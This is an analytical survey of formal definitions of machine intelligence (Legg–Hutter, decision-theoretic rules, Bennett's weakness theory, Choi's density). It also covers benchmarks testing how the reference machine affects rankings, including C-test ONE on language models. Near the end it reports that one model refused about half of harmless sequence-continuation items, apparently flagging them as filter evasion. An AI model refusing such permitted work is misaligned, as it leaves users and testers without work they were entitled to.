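Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. In practice, testers therefore cannot publish a free ultrafilter for others to check, as they can a reference machine.

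### Judging agents by their worst case

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. They argue that people differ enormously in what they call simple, and suspect that superintelligent machines might too. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more probable than complex ones, since the two coexist throughout nature. The first objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simplicity an exact meaning once someone has chosen the machine used to measure program length. The second still applies, because choosing that machine gives no evidence that environments with short programs on it are more probable.

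Dominitz and Manski use decision theory in place of Occam's razor. A decision maker has a set of possible actions and a set of possible states of the world, and knows how good each action would be in each state. The decision maker first discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. (If the actions are policies and the states are all the computable environments, Leike and Hutter's theorem means that this step discards nothing.) There are several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions. One is to weight the states and pick the action with the best average result, as Legg and Hutter do. Two others use no weights. *Maximin* picks the action whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best available action in a given state. Dominitz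 and Manski do not claim that any of these rules is more intelligent than the others.

Worst-case rules still depend on which environments we include. The table starts with the two environments in which A scores 0.9 and 0.3 and B scores 0.5 and 0.6, then adds one environment at a time.

| Environments admitted | Worst scores | Maximin winner | Largest regrets | Minimax-regret winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
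| The original two | A 0.3, B 0.5 | B | A 0.3, B 0.4 | A |
| The original two and one where A scores 0.1 and B 0.6 | A 0.1, B 0.5 | B | A 0.5, B 0.4 | B |
| The original two and one where A scores 0.4 and B 0.2 | A 0.3, B 0.2 | A | A 0.3, B 0.4 | A |
| The original two and hell, where both score 0 | A 0, B 0 | Tie | A 0.3, B 0.4 | A |

The two rules disagree about the original pair of environments, and adding a single environment can reverse the result of either rule. Under minimax regret, adding an agent can also reverse the result. Suppose that agent D scores 0.1 in the first original environment and 1.0 in the second. A's largest regret rises to 0.7 while B's stays at 0.4, so B overtakes A, although D comes last with 0.8. Adding an agent can't reverse Alexander's comparisons, because they depend only on the two agents being compared.

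Admitting every computable environment would avoid the choice, but then the rules can't separate the agents. Hell is computable and every agent scores 0 there, so all agents tie under maximin. For minimax regret, consider an environment that pays 1 if the agent's first ten moves match a secret sequence of lefts and rights and pays nothing otherwise. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and any agent must have a chance of 1/1,024 or less of playing at least one of them. Its regret in the environment with that secret sequence is at least 0.999. Longer sequences bring the figure as close to 1 as we like, so all agents tie again. (This uses Legg and Hutter's rule that total reward can't exceed 1. If late rewards count for less, random choice can help an agent, but every agent with a fixed first move still has a largest regret of 1.)

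Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of states. In one of their examples, an American election poll of May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached had responded. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. With squared error as the measure of loss, and ignoring sampling error, minimax regret picks the middle of that range, which is about 50 percent. If we assume that the people who didn't respond were just like those who did, the estimate is 54.4 percent. If we assume instead that Trump's support among them was between 0 and 10 points lower, the range is about 44.5 to 54.4 percent and the estimate is 49.5, so the same rule and data now predict a minority instead of a majority.

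For this reason Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence might be the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, without ruling out too much or ignoring what is known. They doubt that AI based on current machine learning will surpass humans at this, but they base their argument on published methods for handling missing data, not on tests of AI systems. They also admit that their definition is still vague because the words "realistic" and "credible" are vague.

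One advantage of a set of possibilities over a set of weights is that evidence can rule some possibilities out. A pollster, for example, could follow up a sample of the people who didn't respond. If an agent will run a particular warehouse, the owners can learn a good deal about the conditions it will meet and leave out environments that conflict with them. An agent meant to be the best possible in general has no particular job, so no such facts are available to narrow the set.

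## Does it help to define intelligence by the physical system instead of the software?

The criteria discussed so far treat an agent as a rule for choosing actions and ignore the machine that carries it out. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that this omission makes claims about the most intelligent agent subjective. He would define intelligence by the whole physical system, including its body and surroundings.

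### Computational dualism

Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. Bennett says that AI researchers have kept this picture but replaced the gland with a Turing machine. He calls this mistake *computational dualism*, which means treating intelligence as a property of software, as if the hardware had no effect on what the software does. A Python program needs an interpreter, usually written in C and compiled to machine code, and a processor that runs this code according to the laws of physics. If any of these layers changes, the same program may behave differently.

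He writes the arrangement as f₁(f₂(f₃)), where f₃ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₁ is the environment. Success depends on all three, so a claim about f₃ alone holds only for a particular f₂. For AIXI, he identifies f₂ with the reference machine and says Leike and Hutter's proofs demonstrate the problem.

Bennett is right about software, but the proofs are about agents, which Legg and Hutter define as complete rules from histories to actions. If two computers ran the same program differently, they would count as two agents with separate scores. The measure's reference machine only weights the environments and doesn't interpret the agent, so a different reference machine can change AIXI's rank even if AIXI behaves exactly the same. Describing the whole physical system would settle what an agent does in a given environment, but not how much weight each environment should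 get.

Bennett also thinks that Pareto optimality is "far from trivial" when we consider the environment, interpreter and software together. But Leike and Hutter's proof still holds when the interpreter is fixed, because it varies only the environment. If we fix the environment too, we can rank agents, but only for that environment.

### From states to tasks

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett's survey of the field, describes his alternative as "moving the problem of interpretation outside the environment". He starts with a set of *states* and assumes only that they differ from one another, because he wants definitions that hold in every conceivable world. A *declarative program* is any set of states. It is a fact, true in the states it contains and false in all others, rather than a list of instructions.

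A physical system can embody only some facts. Bennett calls a selection of facts a *vocabulary*, and the vocabulary determines an *abstraction layer*, which consists of everything the system can realise. A *statement* is any group of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state. Bennett normally assumes the vocabulary is finite because the Bekenstein bound, a result in physics, limits how much information a bounded region can contain.

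One of Bennett's examples is a nand gate, a component with two inputs and a result that is off only when both inputs are on. Its vocabulary has three facts: the first input is on (F), the second input is on (S), and the result is on (R). Seven statements are possible: F, S, R, F+S, F+R, S+R and the empty statement, which contains no facts. F+S+R is impossible because the result is off when both inputs are on. Leaving a fact out doesn't deny it, so F leaves open whether the second input or the result is on.

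A *completion* of a statement is any statement that contains it. The completions of F are F itself, F+S and F+R. A *task* consists of input statements and a list of the completions of those inputs that count as correct outputs. A *policy* is also a statement, and following it means choosing only outputs that contain it. A policy is correct if the outputs it allows are exactly the correct ones.

Take the task whose only input is F (the first input is on) and whose only correct output is F+R (the result is on too). Policy R is correct because it allows only F+R out of the three completions of F. Policy F+R is also correct. Policy S gives F+S, which is wrong, and the empty policy allows all three completions.

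The *weakness* of a policy is the number of statements that contain it. R has a weakness of 3, because R, F+R and S+R contain it. F+R has a weakness of 1. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest correct policy, or as he puts it, "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." If the agent later gets S as its input, it chooses S+R under policy R but has no possible output under policy F+R.

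The *utility* of a task is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Here it is 3 − 1 = 2. The higher a task's utility, the more an agent can gain by choosing a weak policy.

### Are weak policies more likely to generalise?

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) presents three proofs about a learner that knows a small task, called the child, and has to find a policy that is also correct for a larger task, called the parent. The parent has more inputs and may have more correct outputs. The proofs assume that all tasks are equally probable. Bennett concludes from the first proof that choosing the weakest correct policy is enough to give the best chance of success, and from the second that it is also necessary.

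The third concludes that choosing the shortest policy, the one with the fewest facts, is neither. Bennett gives an artificial language of six statements in which a policy with one fact has a weakness of 2 and a policy with two facts has a weakness of 4. Both are correct, so length and weakness select different policies. (By his own definition, the language should also include every part of those six statements. The example then fails, but one can build others that obey the definition.)

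The first proof is a counting argument, and the gate is a small enough example to check it on. Four of the seven statements (S, R, S+R and the empty statement) aren't completions of F. In Bennett's formula, any selection from these four is a possible addition to the correct outputs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. A policy's probability is the fraction of these selections in which every statement contains the policy. Policy R has 2² = 4 such selections, for a probability of 1/4, and policy F+R has only 1, for a probability of 1/16.

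But this is not a count of tasks as Bennett defines them, because a task specifies both inputs and correct outputs. For any given set of inputs, a policy allows one set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one task with those inputs. There are 62 ways to add inputs to the child task (the definition doesn't allow all seven statements to be inputs at once), so the two policies tie, with each correct for 62 parent tasks.

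For example, suppose the inputs are F and S. If the correct outputs are F+R and S+R, policy R is correct and policy F+R isn't. If the only correct output is F+R, policy F+R is correct and policy R isn't, because R also allows S+R. When all tasks are equally probable, so are these two cases. The same reasoning works in any finite vocabulary, so under the printed definitions a weaker policy never has an advantage over another correct one, which is another no-free-lunch result.

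The second proof has a related gap. A policy fails if it allows fewer outputs than the parent task requires, or too many. The proof covers only the first kind of failure, which is less likely for a weaker policy.

Bennett revised the first proof in his thesis, crediting Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks. The new version treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, on the grounds that they represent the same goal in different circumstances. This helps weak policies. All 62 successes of policy F+R have the same correct output, F+R, so they count as one. Policy R's successes fall into three groups, so R wins 3 to 1.

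However, this merging hides failures. Policy R gets credit for the goal "only F+R is correct" because it succeeds with 3 of the 62 possible sets of inputs, even though it fails with the other 59. The table compares several ways of counting for this child task.

| How the parent tasks are counted | Credit for policy R | Credit for policy F+R |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination of inputs and correct outputs counts separately | 62 | 62 |
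| Tasks with the same correct outputs count as one, and one success is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Tasks with the same correct outputs count as one, with credit for the share of input sets that succeed | 1.25 | 1 |
| The formula in the proof | 4 | 1 |

(The formula gives 4 instead of 3 because it includes a case in which R is a correct output and S+R isn't. No inputs can produce that case under policy R.)

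Each of the first three rows gives equal weight to something, and someone has to choose what. Whether the weaker policy wins, and by how much, depends on that choice.

### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett also tested his rule on binary addition and multiplication. For each operation, he joined each of the 16 possible four-bit inputs to its four-bit answer, giving 16 strings of eight bits. In each trial, he gave a program some of these strings as examples, and it found the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them. He then deleted the same bit from all 16 strings and had each policy fill it in. A policy generalised if it reproduced exactly the 16 correct strings. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

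| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest policies did at least as well as the shortest throughout, and about two to three times as well with 10 or 14 examples. They also came closer when they failed. With 10 examples of addition, the weakest policies recovered 91 percent of the correct strings on average, while the shortest recovered 69 percent.

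The paper summarises this as 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest policies. The extremes are the least reliable figures, because the difference between 11 and 10 percent is well within the margin of error, and a 1 percent success rate in at most 256 trials means no more than three successes. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, later called the result an improvement of 110 to 500 percent, but going from 10 to 11 percent is an improvement of only 10 percent. The thesis adds that weak policies have a greater advantage when there are fewer examples. For multiplication, the ratio is highest with six examples, but for addition, it rises from 1.1 with six to 2.8 with fourteen.

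The experiment is still evidence for weak policies, at least for addition and multiplication in the logical language Bennett chose. It doesn't test the theorem, because both operations are highly regular, and a task drawn at random from all possible tasks would almost never be so regular.

### Why short explanations often work

Short explanations often generalise, which is puzzling if length doesn't matter. Bennett attributes this to confounding. People who ride in ambulances are more likely to die than other people, because serious injury makes both more likely. He argues that weakness similarly causes generalisation, and that weak policies also tend to be short.

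Weak policies tend to be short because of how vocabularies arise. If a vocabulary contained every possible fact, a single fact could replace any statement. For example, the fact that contains exactly the states in which F and R are both true could replace F+R. Every policy would then be equally simple, which is why Bennett calls complexity an illusion. Real systems have finite vocabularies, so they can't have a single fact for everything. Engineers design computer languages to express what people commonly need, and natural selection favours bodies that can express versatile policies, so both processes give weak policies short forms.

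Bennett's thesis extends this by arguing that organisms adapt more efficiently than AI because they delegate control to lower levels, such as individual cells, whereas in a computer usually only the top layer adapts.

This is a plausible explanation of why simplicity is a useful guide for people, and it agrees with the earlier finding that complexity depends on the reference machine. But weakness also depends on a choice of language. Consider a world with four states, numbered 1 to 4, and a vocabulary of two facts. The first is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and the second in states 1, 3 and 4. Each has a weakness of 2. If we add a fact that is true only in state 2, the weakness of the first rises to 3, because a new statement contains it, and the second stays at 2. If we instead add a fact that is true only in state 3, the second becomes the weaker one. If both original facts were correct policies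 for some task, the choice under Bennett's rule would depend on which fact we added, even though the world and the original facts had not changed.

The vocabulary therefore plays much the same role in Bennett's theory as the reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's. Bennett can reply that physics determines a body's vocabulary, whereas the person measuring chooses the reference machine. This difference makes weakness objective relative to a given body. But to compare two bodies, he needs a standard that doesn't depend on either one's vocabulary.

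### An upper bound on intelligence

Bennett's standard is the complete vocabulary, which contains every fact. He defines a task in it, then considers the version that each smaller vocabulary can express. This lets him ask which body suits the task, as well as which policy. By his theorem, the most intelligent choice for a given task is a vocabulary that gives the task the highest utility, together with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. Utility is highest in the complete vocabulary. He offers this as a replacement for AIXI at the top of the scale, one that applies to embodied systems.

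The theorem relies on the assumption that weaker policies are more likely to generalise, so it also has the problem of how to count tasks. Another problem is that adding useless facts can increase utility. Suppose we give the gate a fourth fact that is true in every state. Every statement now has a second version that includes this fact. The weakness of policy R doubles to 6, the number of correct outputs to 2, and the utility to 4. Yet the gate works as before, and the agent can do nothing new. The paper notes that, beyond a certain point, greater utility may not lead to better policies.

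In the complete vocabulary, a fact is weaker if it is true in more states, so weakness depends on how many states there are. If "the window is open" and "the door is open" are each true in three states, they are equally weak. But if we distinguish two versions of a state in which only the window is open, the first fact is true in four states and is now weaker than the second. Bennett would say that reality determines what the states are, so we can't choose how to divide them. But he also calls the set of states "unknowable and infinite". With infinitely many states, every policy with a finite number of facts has the same infinite weakness in the complete vocabulary, and utility becomes infinity minus infinity, so the bound can't be used to identify a best policy.

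The theorem also identifies the best policy and body only for a given task, and another task may need a different policy and body. Calling one system the most intelligent overall would require combining its performance on many tasks, which again raises the question of how to weight them.

He infers from the bound that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed. No physical system can have the complete vocabulary, and even a very large vocabulary might make tasks intractable. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* adds that finding the best hardware would require searching infinitely many possible bodies.

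These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build a perfect agent. But human brains are finite too, so a machine could be far below the bound and still greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain that matters. A system can also be dangerous without being anywhere near perfect.

### Is the environment impartial?

Bennett defends weighting all tasks equally by arguing that the environment makes only one kind of value judgment, which is whether something exists. Any goal beyond that is a further value judgment, so favouring some tasks would attribute preferences to the environment that it doesn't have. In his thesis, he calls any unequal weighting an unnecessary assumption.

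The argument doesn't justify going from having no preferences to giving equal weights. A loaded die has no preferences, but it doesn't land on every face equally often. Similarly, how often a kind of task comes up depends on the world, and the environment can produce some tasks far more often than others.

Bennett's account of purpose also suggests weighting tasks unequally. He argues, in a part of the thesis headed "The environment has an opinion", that things which persist are, in a minimal sense, what ought to exist, and that all other goals derive from the goal of persisting. An organism's correct outputs are those that keep it alive. But the problems that threaten organisms are a tiny and unusual selection of all possible tasks. Bennett uses that kind of selection to explain why living things have useful vocabularies, yet he leaves it out when he calculates which policies are best.

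Bennett also responds to Gabriel Simmons's comment on whether the theory can handle problems with several categories, such as sorting pictures of cats, dogs and horses. Bennett answers that one can treat each category as a separate task and combine them. He also notes Simmons's suggestion of adding facts to the vocabulary to tell the categories apart. This seems to resolve the difficulty. As Bennett reports them, neither Belrose's criticism nor Simmons's concerns his reasons for giving tasks equal weights.

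### Measuring intelligence per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also starts from physical systems but keeps the description lengths that Bennett rejects. The *intelligence density* of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify the system, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs that it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to give a shorter description of the other. A single logic gate has two outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is 0.25. A table of single-digit multiplications has 100 entries of about 7 bits each and a density of about 0.01. For a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, the density would be around 10^−400, however convincing the replies were.

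A multiplication program, by contrast, stays the same length as it handles longer and longer numbers, so its density grows without limit. Choi says such a system *knows* its domain, whereas the tables only memorize.

Choi compares intelligence density to temperature, which every physical system has some amount of. If two judges disagree about whether outputs are independent, "there is a fact of the matter, given by K", where K is Kolmogorov complexity. But Choi also says that the density depends on the domain and the level of description, and that the choice of universal machine can change K by up to a constant. A brain described as producing sentences and the same brain described as molecules folding proteins count as two different systems. Choi regards this as correct because intelligence is always specific to a domain.

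The density therefore depends on the description language, and changing the language can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems have the same number of outputs, N, with log N equal to 100, and their descriptions take 1,000 and 1,100 bits. Their densities are 0.100 and 0.091, so the first system ranks higher. In another language, with a ready-made part that suits the second system, the descriptions might take 1,300 and 1,150 bits. The densities would then be 0.077 and 0.087, and the second system would rank higher.

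The distinction between knowing and memorizing doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine can't turn a fixed length into one that keeps growing, so a system that counts as knowing multiplication under one machine counts as knowing it under all of them. Like asymptotic optimality, though, the distinction doesn't rank the systems that pass, because all their densities grow without limit. The formula alone would also count a program that copies its input as knowing, since the program is short and its outputs are as varied as its inputs. To exclude it, one has to require outputs that are correct for the domain, as Choi's account of knowing does. Someone then has to choose the domain and decide what counts as correct.

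The classification also depends on what we count as part of the system. Choi says that a circuit for adding numbers doesn't know addition, because it needs about twice as many gates to add numbers twice as long. A program for addition does know it, because Choi leaves working memory out of the description. But a laptop running that program has a fixed amount of memory, so it also needs more hardware once the numbers get long enough. The laptop therefore knows addition if we describe it as a program with unlimited working memory, but not if we describe it as a very large circuit.

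## How much does the reference machine matter in tests that have been run?

Leike and Hutter proved that some reference machines reverse the ranking of agents. Their proofs don't show how much the ranking would change between machines that a tester might actually choose. To find out, researchers have built tests from the theory and run them with different machines, first in 2011 on simple learning programs and again in autumn 2026 on current language models.

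### Random programs as environments

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Shane Legg and Joel Veness estimate an agent's Legg–Hutter score by sampling environments. They generate random programs in BF, a language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the numbers on it, looping, reading and writing. Each program is an environment that reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sample already favours simple environments and the agent's score can be its average reward. Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any round.

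Legg and Veness compared six agents. The simplest acts at random, and the next tracks the average reward for each action but ignores what it observes. Three others use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the six finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost first place because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order.

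Legg and Veness then modified the machine. They changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, gave the observations more space, swapped the order of reward and observation, and let programs run longer. They report that the results were qualitatively the same each time. Episode length therefore affected the ranking more than these changes to the machine did.

However, the changes were small. Every modified machine still ran BF, so an environment with a short program before the change probably had a short one afterwards. Legg and Veness expected a machine like the Lisp programming language to favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog to favour those that are easy to describe with logical rules, but they tested neither.

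Part of the order was also almost guaranteed, because one version of Q-learning includes another as a special case, and Legg and Veness searched for the settings that gave each version its best score on the test. When both are tuned this way, the more general version can't score lower than the other on any reference machine, apart from sampling error.

Legg and Veness admit that they provide only "one data point". BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, which gave them some hope that it wasn't special.

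In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed sampling games instead of arbitrary programs. They conceded that restricting the environments introduces a bias, but thought games would keep the test general and practical. They suggested measuring a game's complexity by the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time.

### Program length plus running time

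The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced this way of combining length and time, which is called Kt. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits, and an object's Kt is the lowest total of any program that produces it. Levin showed that a search that runs all programs in parallel, giving more time to shorter ones, finds the 20-bit program within about 2^20 × 1,024 steps, or roughly a billion. Each additional bit of Kt doubles that limit, which makes Kt a natural measure of how hard a pattern is to find.

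Kt also depends on the reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that an invariance theorem for Kt requires machines that can imitate each other in linear time. If one machine takes at most eight times as long to imitate another, Kt rises by no more than three bits plus the length of the interpreter. If imitation squares the running time, the logarithm of the running time doubles, so no fixed limit on the increase in Kt holds for all programs.

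José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, in which people or programs continue sequences of letters. Their reference machine was very small, with three registers, and they found the shortest programs by trying every possible program. According to Legg and Veness, finding a single 15-symbol program this way took over two trillion runs.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the small machine with a language model. In the new test, C-test ONE, a program is a prompt in ordinary English, and its running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produces before it finishes the answer.

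The improbability of a prompt takes the place of its length. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a token with probability 1/2^n counts as n bits. A prompt of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32 therefore counts as 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 bits. Common phrases come to fewer bits than strange ones, as they would in a code with short names for things people often say.

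An item's difficulty is the amount of information in the smallest hint that gets the reference machine to continue the sequence correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the machine uses. The hint's information is measured given the start of the sequence, so it includes only what the visible terms don't reveal. If the machine needs no hint, the difficulty is just the logarithm.

A sequence also needs one clearly best continuation. The start a, b, b, c, c doesn't have one, because "write the nth letter n times" continues it with c, "one a, then each later letter twice" continues it with d, and neither rule is much simpler. C-test ONE rejects an item if any rival rule fits the visible terms, continues them differently and takes no more bits to state than the best rule plus a margin. The margin is the number of bits the machine needs to state the shortest possible exception, which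 is 20.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

### A sequence of reversed months

One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The rule reverses the name of each month, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number, so January gives yra1 and June gives enu6. The shortest statement of the rule is 128.3 bits long on Qwen3-14B, and a rival rule would disqualify the item if it could be stated in 148.9 bits or less. The shortest rival available, which lists the five terms and then repeats a constant, is 159.5 bits long.

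Without a hint, Qwen3-14B treated the letters as numbers and looked for differences between them. With the hint "nth month" (38.4 bits), it recognized the months but got only 4 of the next 20 terms right. With "Month names reversed" (39.5 bits), it got all 20 right after 1,792 tokens. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,792, which is 10.8, to the hint's 39.5 bits gives the item a difficulty of 50.3 bits. This is probably a few bits too high, because Hernández-Orallo's program calculated a value of 38.0 bits for the hint "Months reversed" but never tried it.

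The same item was much harder for the other reference machines. Qwen3-8B (a smaller model of the same family) and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both failed with every short hint they received. They needed a statement of the whole rule, which made the difficulty 113.5 bits for Qwen3-8B and 127.7 bits for Phi-4-reasoning.

### The results on one machine

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 items and checked them by running each rule again from scratch, and 107 gave the same sequence each time. The choice of reference machine affects the remaining two steps. First, the complexity the machine assigns determines whether a rival disqualifies the item. Then, to certify the item, the machine has to continue the sequence correctly with some hint or rule.

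| Reference machine | Items with no close rival | Certified items | Correlation of difficulty with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 |

For the last column, twelve other models each made three attempts at every item, and an attempt succeeded if the model got the next five terms right. The correlation compares the order of the items by difficulty with their order by success rate, so −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. On Qwen3-14B's scale, the models succeeded in 82 percent of attempts at items below 50 bits and in 10 percent of attempts at items above 190 bits.

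The difficulty scale therefore predicts success well, although cruder measures come close. On the same 51 items, the number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlates with success at −0.68, and a version of the difficulty scale that omits running time correlates at −0.78. On Phi-4's items, the character count correlates much more weakly, at −0.36.

Hernández-Orallo checked the items afterwards and found simpler readings that the rival rule had missed. In one, the models continued the nursery rhyme after "Mary had a little lamb". Three of the 51 items certified on Qwen3-14B had such a reading, and removing them strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

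### What happened when the machine changed

A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success curve passes 50 percent. These abilities correlate at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other tests. The table gives estimates for the ten strongest models, each the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's published curve passes two thirds and one third. Rounding limits the accuracy of these estimates to about half a bit.

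| Model tested | Ability on Qwen3-14B (bits) | Ability on Qwen3-8B (bits) | Ability on Phi-4-reasoning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 159.5 | 238.5 | 151.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (with fallback) | 150.5 | 221 | 152.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143.5 | 205 | 142 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | 140.5 | 202.5 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 140.5 | 195.5 | 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (with fallback) | 132.5 | 190.5 | 133.5 |
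| GPT-5 nano | 109.5 | 173 | 106.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 148 | 93.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 120.5 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 124.5 | 98 |

The ranking hardly changes with the reference machine. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders, is 0.99 between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, 0.92 between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and 0.95 between Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

Even with a correlation of 0.92, the top-ranked model can change with the reference machine. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 9 bits on Qwen3-14B and by 17.5 on Qwen3-8B, but on Phi-4 it appears to be third, about one bit behind Opus 5. That difference is far too small to mean much with 38 items. Lower in the ranking, Haiku 4.5 is about 10 bits ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Qwen3-14B and 20 bits behind it on Phi-4.

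Changing the reference machine shifts the scale much more than the ranking. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B as the reference machine are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same items. Hernández-Orallo compares this to a change of unit, like switching between two temperature scales that both start at absolute zero. The comparison suits the abilities, which are very nearly proportional across the machines.

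Changing the reference machine can move the difficulties of individual items in opposite directions. One item has a difficulty of 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4, while another has 97 on Qwen3-14B and 12 on Phi-4. A statement such as "this problem has a difficulty of 97 bits" therefore means little unless it names the machine. An ability is less sensitive to the choice of machine because it depends on dozens of items, and many of these shifts cancel out.

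Shifts would matter more if the leading models often succeeded on different items. In one item, the terms are symbols of chemical elements whose atomic numbers come from two merged doubling sequences. Sonnet 5 continued it correctly in all three attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all three because it found the doubling but not the second sequence. Another item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Sol got it right all three times and Sonnet never did. A test made up of items like the first would rank Sonnet higher. Only Qwen3-14B certified the first item, but both it and Qwen3-8B certified the second, so switching to Qwen3-8B removes a success for Sonnet and keeps one for Sol.

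### Why the rankings agree

The invariance theorem can't explain why the rankings agree so closely, because an interpreter between two language models could be enormous. The obvious way to make one model imitate another exactly would be to write out all the imitated model's parameters. For Qwen3-14B, stored at 4 bits per parameter, that is about 56 billion bits, while the hardest item in the test has a difficulty of 380.

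The models probably agree because they were trained on similar text, so they assign high probability to similar phrases. Two of the three are also from the same family. None of them resembles the contrived machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs, and Hernández-Orallo didn't try to build a language model that would favour a particular system.

The design of the test also limits how much a change of machine can matter. All three machines started from the same 107 sequences, and changing the machine could only affect which sequences were rejected and how difficult the rest were rated. In the Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, a new machine can give almost all the weight to an environment that had almost none before.

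C-test ONE gives every certified item the same weight when it fits a model's curve, however difficult the item is. If it halved an item's weight for each bit of difficulty, as the Legg–Hutter measure does for complexity, switching from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-8B would divide the weight of the reversed months by about 10^19. The agreement is therefore little evidence of how stable a ranking with such weights would be.

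Qwen3-8B's hardest certified item has a difficulty of 190 bits, but at least five models have abilities above that. The strongest models solved at least 80 percent of the items in every difficulty band, so the points where they would fall to 50 percent are extrapolated. The correlation of 0.99 is based partly on these estimates.

The items are in English and mostly draw on Western culture. In the item about tastes, the 13 visible terms are all sweet, sour, salty or bitter, and the correct continuation is umami. The most common wrong answer returns to sweet, as someone who had learned that there are four tastes would write. Hernández-Orallo regards such knowledge as a legitimate part of what the test measures, and suggests using other models to make tests for other languages and cultures. Until someone makes such tests, nobody knows whether a reference machine trained mainly on Chinese or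 Arabic texts, with items to match, would give the same ranking.

Some of the scores come from more than one model. Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 requests on the items with no close rival under Qwen3-14B, perhaps because its safety filters flagged strings like "hcr3" as attempts to get around them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions of three Anthropic models that pass refused requests to another model. He estimates that the other model supplied about two fifths of the answers for Fable 5.1, a tenth for Opus 5 and almost none for Sonnet 5. So a combination of models produced Fable's second place on Phi-4.

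### A machine favours itself

Hernández-Orallo also tested whether a reference machine has an advantage on its own scale. He gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 the 28 items that both had certified. Qwen3-14B solved 21 and Phi-4 solved 15. Each model's successes and failures correlated more strongly with its own difficulty scale than with the other's, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4. For the twelve other models, the two scales were almost equally good predictors, with average correlations of −0.35 and −0.33.

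The evidence is limited because these were some of the easiest items and the two models ran under slightly different conditions. But a machine certifies only items it can continue with some description, so the selection favours it. Hernández-Orallo therefore left the reference machines out of the ranking. This avoids the most direct bias, but a system closely related to a reference machine could still benefit.

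The choice of machine matters most at the top of the scale, where the test is meant to measure systems stronger than today's. Hernández-Orallo argues that a weak model can certify questions that the strongest models mostly fail. Ten items are above 190 bits, all of them certified on Qwen3-14B alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten in most of its attempts. Two of these items seem difficult because Qwen3-14B has to be given lists that stronger models already know, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models usually solve them. The other eight are hard for nearly every model, which suggests that their high difficulty reflects more than a gap in one machine's knowledge.

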